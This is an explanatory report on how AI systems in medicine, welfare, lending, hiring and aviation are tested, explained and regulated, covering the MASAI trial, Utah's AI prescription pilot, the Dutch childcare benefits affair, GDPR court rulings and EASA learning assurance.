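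In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other group, one radiologist read the mammograms that Transpara scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial provides no evidence about letting the program read alone.

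The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that screening missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support passed narrowly. ecancer's article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI had reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no reduction or a modest increase.

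*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These are benefits in a country short of radiologists, even if AI only matches the old practice on interval cancers.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this is harder to interpret. It is the share of all the cancers, found at screening or in the interval, that screening caught:

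6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Any extra cancer found at screening raises this figure, including one that would never have harmed the woman. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have come to light before the next screening round. Some may have been dangerous tumours found early enough to help, and others harmless ones that led to unnecessary treatment. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results can't show how many were of each kind.

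The trial tested version 1.7 of the software. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. Because the top score determines which mammograms get a second radiologist, an update can change both the workload and the errors. Strictly, the trial's results apply to the new version only if someone shows that it is at least as good in the same procedure.

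MASAI also indicates roughly how large outcome trials need to be. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers test devices on at least 2,000 patients in outcome trials after clearance. At MASAI's rates, a trial of 2,000 women would produce fewer than two interval cancers in each group, far too few to compare. Two thousand patients might be enough to test a sepsis alarm, because deaths from sepsis are common, but not to test a tool for screening healthy people.

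A good trial can miss harms that develop with long use. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of those examined with AI support and 40.4% of those examined without it. But in a separate study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using it routinely. That study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop. If doctors did lose skill, the drop is an example of the dependence that advocates of early proof worry about.

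### Prescriptions in Utah

Doctors can reject bad suggestions from the systems described so far, but they can also fail to use good ones. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Advocates of autonomous medical AI can cite such results, although written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned.

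The FDA has previously allowed an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease to act without a specialist. In a prospective trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and met targets that the FDA had agreed to in advance. The task was narrow, and researchers could check every answer.

Utah has taken a different approach to prescriptions. In January 2026 it agreed to waive certain state rules for 12 months so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

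1. A doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. A doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI has issued it.
3. The AI issues renewals and doctors check a random sample.

The company must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report monthly, preserves patients' right to sue, and allows the state to end the pilot at any time for any reason. The agreement is expressly not an endorsement of the technology.

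The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is more than a clerical task, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and consider whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The state refused, replying that doctors were still approving every renewal and that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch.

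The reply defends the first phase well, but the board objects mainly to what comes later. The evidence for moving to later phases will largely be how often the AI's decisions match doctors' decisions. Doctronic has said that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). A figure like that can mean very little for renewals. If doctors would refuse one renewal in 100, a program that approved everything would match their decisions 99% of the time and miss every dangerous case. The agreement sensibly requires separate figures for approvals and refusals.

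Automation bias could also inflate the rate, because the doctors in the first phase are reviewing a decision the AI has already made. The evidence would be better if some of them decided before seeing the AI's answer. Neither the doctor nor the AI can allow for a fact they haven't been given. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, a condition that was not in place when the pilot started.

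Random checks in the third phase would catch common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one in 1,000 renewals, and doctors check 5% of renewals. On average, the AI would issue 20,000 renewals, about 20 of them dangerous, before a doctor checked a dangerous one. The state could find such mistakes sooner by checking a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs and following up patients who later go to hospital.

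### What clinicians would require

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three preconditions for letting AI prescribe without a doctor's approval, and reports a survey of 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs. Hardly any supported autonomous AI for new prescriptions. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

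The first precondition is that the AI hands a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that its confidence is calibrated. If a calibrated system is 95% sure in each of 1,000 cases, it is right in about 950. An overconfident system might be right in only 800, so allowing it to act when it is 95% sure would result in 200 errors instead of about 50. About 67% of the clinicians said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism for handing over cases. They rated an uncalibrated one less safe than none, presumably because it would give false reassurance.

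Utah's rules require the AI to hand over cases that are complex, contradictory or outside its guidelines. These cases overlap with those where the AI has low confidence, but this requirement doesn't oblige the company to show that the AI can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

The second precondition is that the AI should distinguish two reasons for being unsure. When the evidence supports several treatments about equally, 71% of clinicians wanted to see the options side by side. When the AI has seen too few patients like this one, 47% wanted no recommendation, while 37% still wanted the options. LaRocco and colleagues favour giving no recommendation in the second case because a doctor might defer to one that has no sound basis.

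The third is a record of the AI's reasoning for each decision, so that people can audit it and assign blame. This is the closest of the three to a demand for interpretability, and the survey supports it least. The researchers didn't ask about such a record directly. They asked who would be responsible after a patient had a bad reaction, and respondents blamed clinicians who had reviewed and agreed with the AI slightly more when the AI had reported uncertainty, by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5.

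Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey is evidence of what would make clinicians willing to work with such a system, but not of what would make the system safe. LaRocco and colleagues accept that a system meeting all three conditions would look more like a closely supervised assistant than an autonomous prescriber. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would go much further and let AI itself qualify as a prescriber if the government authorised it.

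### Less proof before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA has not decided what to require of medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asks for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. One question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring later.

There is a good argument for relying on evidence from a chatbot's current use. Its maker can't test every question patients might ask, and may have replaced the tested version by the time a long trial ends. Evidence from current use would at least apply to the current version. The FDA already makes a similar trade-off when it approves some drugs on early signs of benefit.

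But the exchange is only worthwhile if the monitoring works, and the existing system seems to miss a lot. Lin and colleagues found no reports of adverse events for 95% of the AI devices they studied. Nearly all the existing reports were about malfunctions, which people notice more easily than a plausible wrong answer. Of the 182 recalls in Lee and colleagues' study, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. Outside researchers found the problem with Epic's model, and many hospitals kept the old version anyway.

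Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. The FDA could require that evidence to include a comparison with patients treated without the device. For example, a hospital group could introduce a sepsis alarm one ward at a time in random order, and compare deaths between wards that had it and wards still waiting for it. If the maker produced no results by the deadline, the clearance would lapse without the FDA having to prove that the alarm had harmed anyone.

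## Do systems that decide about people's money, jobs and benefits meet the requirement?

A good clinical trial can justify a sepsis alarm that nobody understands, because patients mainly want to survive. People who lose a benefit, a loan or a job also need to be able to contest the decision. Suppose a program decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 99% of them right, perhaps more than officials did before. The other 1,000 people have to show what is wrong with their decisions to get them corrected. The program's accuracy doesn't help them do that, and it may make officials less willing to listen. This is a separate reason for interpretability, and it would hold even if opaque systems made the fewest mistakes.

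### The argument for a right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model that scored its teachers, and used the scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses cases like this to argue for a moral right:

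1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to plan around the rules that govern them, correct mistakes, and have some say in what the rules are.
2. The interest is weightiest where an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
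5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to them.

Her example for the fourth step is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know how to challenge a "red" score. Vredenburgh thinks they need to know why the employer considered the test relevant, because otherwise they can't argue that it isn't. She doesn't claim that this case shows employers owe an explanation for every rejection.

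On cost, she asks institutions only to state their rules in general terms and say why the rules are appropriate, not to disclose every detail of a decision. Experts such as caseworkers would help people use this information free of charge. Australia's automated system for recovering welfare overpayments shows how a general account can be enough. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had rightly claimed benefits. The system would then bill them. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people didn't need an account of their own case to see why their bills were wrong.

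### Reasons that may be rationalisations

An institution can give a reason that sounds right but played no part in the decision, whether the reason comes from an official or from software that describes a complicated model with a few simple rules. Vredenburgh accepts that such a "pseudo-explanation" could leave people with an illusion of understanding and make it easier for decision-makers to be unfair.

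Part of her reply is that people can often hold an institution to account without knowing its real motives. If a benefits office says it refused a claim because of undeclared savings, and the claimant has no savings, the refusal is wrong whatever the motive. But checking the stated reason doesn't help a claimant who does have undeclared savings if the office investigated her because of her nationality and ignored neighbours who also had undeclared savings. The stated reason is true, but it hides the discrimination. For such cases, Vredenburgh relies on statistics, as American discrimination law does. If the pattern of decisions looks unfair, the institution has to justify how it makes them.

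For systems too complex to describe accurately, her answer depends on the kind of decision. When an important decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from understanding how to comply with the rules. When it distributes a benefit that people compete for, she would allow a more abstract explanation, provided all the competitors are equally able to use it.

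Her claim that explanations are easy to produce is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on methods that imitate an opaque model with a simpler one, and tests have repeatedly found post-hoc explanations unstable or misleading. If no faithful explanation is available for a decision about entitlements, her view comes close to Rudin's, and the institution should use a model people can read.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply explanations that serve these moral purposes, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. An outcome study could show that an office wrongly refuses foreigners more often than citizens, but not whether it was wrong to refuse a particular foreigner, who would still need some way to contest the decision.

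### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for working parents. From 2013 the tax authority, which administers the benefit, used a machine-learning model to give each new claim a risk score, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. The model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect past claims.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation of the affair found that non-citizens got higher scores. People on low incomes also tended to score higher. The system didn't show the reviewing official why a claim had scored highly, so the official had to look for a fault without knowing what it might be.

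The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €500 of her own share might have to repay the whole €10,000. Many families lost their savings or their homes. The model didn't cause all of this harm, because officials also pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childminding agency, and they chose those groups without using the model.

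Parents had little chance of challenging the decisions. The authority often didn't tell them which document was missing, and those who asked for their files could receive pages that were largely blacked out. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading, so an explanation of the risk score would not have been enough to win an appeal there. Vredenburgh argues more generally that an explanation is no use without an appeals process, and that people can't use an appeals process if they don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

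In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised each victim at least €30,000 and has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, partly because the model used nationality in a discriminatory way.

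Citizenship was an explicit input, so a lawyer who saw the list of inputs could have found that fault and objected immediately, without a sophisticated explanation method. Secrecy was the barrier, as with the COMPAS score in American courts, although a readable model would also have shown how much citizenship counted.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid all these mistakes with Smart Check, a program to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. According to a Trouw article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund also published, the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of the program's effects on privacy and human rights.

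The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of readable additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, none of them a sensitive characteristic such as nationality, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. Developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations.

The first version was still biased. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged migrants and men too often. A model can do this without knowing anyone's nationality if it uses facts that are more common among migrants, such as frequent moves. The developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more in fitting the model. This reduced the bias, and the program passed its tests.

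In 2023 Amsterdam tried the system on about 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It also recommended more investigations than caseworkers did, although the city had hoped for fewer, and was little better than they were at finding the applications that needed investigating. According to MIT Technology Review, which obtained the data with Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city found the system neither fair nor effective. Amsterdam abandoned it after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

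Smart Check is good evidence that a readable model can be unfair. Its developers could see what every input contributed, but they couldn't tell from that how its errors would be distributed among a new group of applicants. Smart Check is weaker evidence that a fair model is impossible, because small pilots give noisy results for subgroups. If a program wrongly flagged 100 of 400 women and 80 of 400 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

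The pilot worked as a condition of deployment should, because the city had set out what the program had to achieve, tested it on a limited number of people, and stopped when it fell short. Applications went back to caseworkers, who may also be biased. The city would have to measure their errors in the same way to know whether applicants are better off.

### What American lenders must tell people

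American law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It may not just say that her credit score was too low. The duty was still in force in 2026.

Vredenburgh uses this law to illustrate her distinction between kinds of decision. Lenders must explain every refusal, while employers must justify their methods only when there is evidence of discrimination. She thinks the difference makes sense because a single loan decision usually matters more than a single job application.

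The explanation can be very limited. The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of employment" is enough, even if she can't tell from it whether she has changed jobs too often or stayed too long in one.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons for a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just qualified. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 15 for debts:

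| | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 29 |
| Average of those who just qualified | 33 | 24 |

Her main problem is her debts under the first method, where she is 14 points short, and her income under the second, where she is 13 points short. Both answers are true, but they would lead her to do different things before applying again. If the model is opaque, the lender also has to estimate how much each factor counted, and standard methods such as LIME and SHAP can give different estimates.

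These notices are still valuable because everyone a lender refuses gets one without having to sue, and they can alert people to errors in their records.

### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, and two judgments have largely settled the question.

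The first is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a rough account of how it calculates scores. It would not tell her which facts it had used or how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

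The Court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's position, nobody would have had to give an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have counted as the decision-maker and the lender wouldn't have known how the score worked.

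Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If it rests on a contract or consent, she can also give her view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene, and the Court expects any authorising law to secure the same rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would move to a score based on 12 published criteria, which suggests that secrecy wasn't essential to its business.

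The second judgment, EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), says what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The information that the agency then gave CK showed her credit standing as very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed much more:

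- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the agency's account

The Court didn't adopt this list, but it held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The agency could, for example, tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). If the agency believes the information includes a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which will weigh the interests on both sides,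 as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible explanation from a second model wouldn't meet it if it didn't match the first model. This is stricter than Vredenburgh's proposal, which allows simplified rules that are only approximately true. But CK can't verify a short, plain-language explanation herself. The Austrian court worried that the right would be worthless if a company could give false information undetected. In practice, she depends on a regulator or judge with the skill to compare the explanation with the model.

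The right also applies only to solely automated decisions, so the Dutch tax authority could have argued that its officials, not the model, decided each claim. After the SCHUFA judgment, the success of that argument would depend on how strongly the officials relied on the score. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit and hiring systems.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that the software is being used.

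The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it. City guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

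In late 2023, 155 students looked for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results:

| | Employers | Published audits | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. The law also lets employers judge whether it covers them. An employer is covered if it relies only on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One company may therefore need an audit while another using the same program doesn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'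 questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call the situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short of that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Not publishing may be rational because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, which probably makes publishing a bad result even riskier.

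The state comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 were known to have published audits, so neither figure covers employers that published nothing.

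The city department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those were arguably the most important recommendations, since a candidate who gets no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

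Candidates wouldn't get an explanation even if employers complied fully with the law. The audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so Behm, whose complaint concerned a disability, would have learned nothing useful from it. Employers also don't have to offer candidates a human assessment instead, unless another law requires it.

The law remained in force in 2026, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) required a study of how such tools affect employees. Several states have gone further. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. It also requires them to tell employees when they use AI. Connecticut's rules took effect in October 2026, and Colorado's follow in January 2027.

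California's No Robo Bosses Act comes closest to what the Washington teachers wanted. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* says that from July 2027 the act will require humans to be involved in firing and discipline. An employer that relies mainly on an automated system for such a decision will have to notify the worker and name a human contact who can answer questions.

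## How are learned systems approved in aircraft and robots?

An aircraft maker can't install software that affects safety until the aviation authority accepts evidence that engineers developed it properly, whereas American lenders and employers can start using a scoring model without asking a regulator first. Aviation authorities are still deciding what evidence to require for learned systems. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, AI already supports many airline operations, but expanding it into safety-critical roles is a different engineering challenge.

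### Why the software rules don't fit a network

Engineers who follow DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests run. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. If every test takes place at 3,000 feet, the line that sounds the warning never runs, and the measurement shows that it is untested.

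Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why neither check works for a neural network. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. And because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, a single test, such as running a runway detector on one photograph, can achieve 100% coverage. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of the existing standards to the shift from written requirements to training data.

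### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to check the data and the training instead. It calls this "learning assurance". In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines the term as the planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well on new data. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the main steps would be:

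1. The company defines the operating domain, including ranges for altitude, weather, light and camera blur.
2. It collects and labels images, and records where each came from. It can divide the domain into boxes, such as "dusk, rain, 500 feet", and count the images in each to find gaps. It keeps the test images separate from the training images.
3. It chooses a type of network and gives a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do in service than in development.
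4. It trains the network and tests it on the separate images, on noisy and foggy ones, and on ones from outside the domain. If the network fails and the company changes the training data in response, it may need a new test set.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and checks that this hasn't changed its behaviour.
6. It checks that all this testing was complete and covered the whole domain.

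The company then freezes the network, because EASA won't yet accept one that keeps learning in service.

The third step is the hardest to carry out. EASA's paper gives a classic formula for the gap between errors in training and errors in use:

gap < √((*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complicated the family of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With a million examples and δ at 5%, a simple family with *d* = 1,000 has a limit of about 9 percentage points. If *d* is a million, the limit is 83 points, which is almost useless to the company. Reducing that limit to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

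EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for neural networks. A company can instead estimate the error rate from a large test set. By another standard formula, about 18,000 independent images are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, whatever the network's size. But a margin of one percentage point is very coarse by aviation's standards, and the estimate holds only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will meet. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) cites critics who think that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and others not at all.

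EASA also wants any safety-related AI system to be explainable, but the explanation it expects depends on the audience. Engineers and accident investigators need details of how the model works, while pilots need information they can use in the time available. A company that can't explain its model well enough has to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, so EASA doesn't require full interpretability.

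For now, aviation's main safeguard is a limit on what learned components may do. Aviation software is assigned a level according to the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Learned components under EASA's 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Not accepted |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Not accepted |
| C | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | Accepted if trained on labelled data |
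| D | A slight loss of safety margin | Accepted |

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level if an independent component backs it up. EASA doesn't allow this reduction for learned components. The aviation industry has not yet solved the problem of assuring a network that could cause a crash, and regulators withhold approval until it is solved.

### What researchers have proved about ACAS Xu

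ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers proposed compressing the table into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 fitted numbers.

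These networks became a standard test for formal verification. In 2017 researchers introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of them. *Vehicle* (2022) describes some of the results. One is that a network treats a sufficiently distant aircraft as no threat under stated conditions. Another is that a network responds safely to a new threat, whatever it advised before.

The proofs use the step that turns negative totals into zero. For any given pattern of "on" neurons (those with positive totals), the network reduces to weighted sums that a program can check exactly. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible on-off patterns, but the program can rule out most of them without examining them individually.

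Even so, the computation required grows quickly. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) checked a property that forbids a network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For one network, an exact method confirmed the property in about half an hour, after dividing the possible outputs into 71,930 sets. An approximate method took about 35 seconds but couldn't confirm it because its ranges were too wide. For another network, both methods succeeded within ten seconds.

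Most of these proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. In flight, each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and the new positions become the network's next input. A series of turns that each look reasonable could still end in a collision. To rule that out, researchers have to analyse the network and the moving aircraft together. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) treats this as the problem of proving that the aircraft can't reach an unsafe position within a fixed time.

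Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed a simplified version of the combined system and found that collisions could occur. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions make the result more convincing, because a system that can fail in easy conditions isn't ready for hard ones. The same assumptions would have cast doubt on a finding of no collisions.

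Researchers proved many statements about the networks, but did not prove that the networks prevent collisions. The comparable system on airliners, TCAS, has level B software. EASA therefore would not currently accept a network that did the same job, even though few networks have had more mathematical scrutiny than these.

### The state of the rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on November 10, 2025. They set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, and was due in 2026 according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement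 learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with no person present.

In the meantime EASA can approve individual systems under special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, while CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA advises using existing rules wherever they work, beginning with low-risk functions, and approving only models that stop learning before deployment. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with designers and developers.

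An early test case was a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so it is level D. Collins submitted a description of the operating domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could meet its rules. This shows that a regulator can approve a network without anyone tracing its weights to requirements. The case is weak evidence that flight controls could be approved the same way, because a bad altitude recommendation usually only wastes fuel and the pilot can ignore it.

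Both regulators have worked with industry on a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the planned publication date and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. The first edition will cover only models trained in advance on labelled data. For aircraft, it stops at level C because the committee hasn't agreed on what to require at levels A and B.

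The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't cover the finished model enough. It wants applicants to measure properties such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The FAA seems right to ask for evidence about both the process and the finished model, since a carefully managed training process can still produce a bad network.

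Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace companies, warn that separate European and American requirements could make learned systems too expensive to certify. They mention tools that would help helicopter crews find casualties and avoid obstacles. Delaying these tools could well lead to deaths. The argument against delay is weaker for airliners, which crash so rarely that a learned system could prevent few deaths.

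### Factory robots and falling humanoids

Robot makers generally don't need a regulator's approval for each new design. Factories rely mainly on ISO 10218, an international safety standard that was revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation in a workplace. The revision is more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs, such as a speed limit or a stop when someone opens a gate, and how reliable they must be. It adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press against or strike a person. It also replaces the term "collaborative robots" with "collaborative applications", since an arm that is safe at low force becomes dangerous if it is holding a knife.

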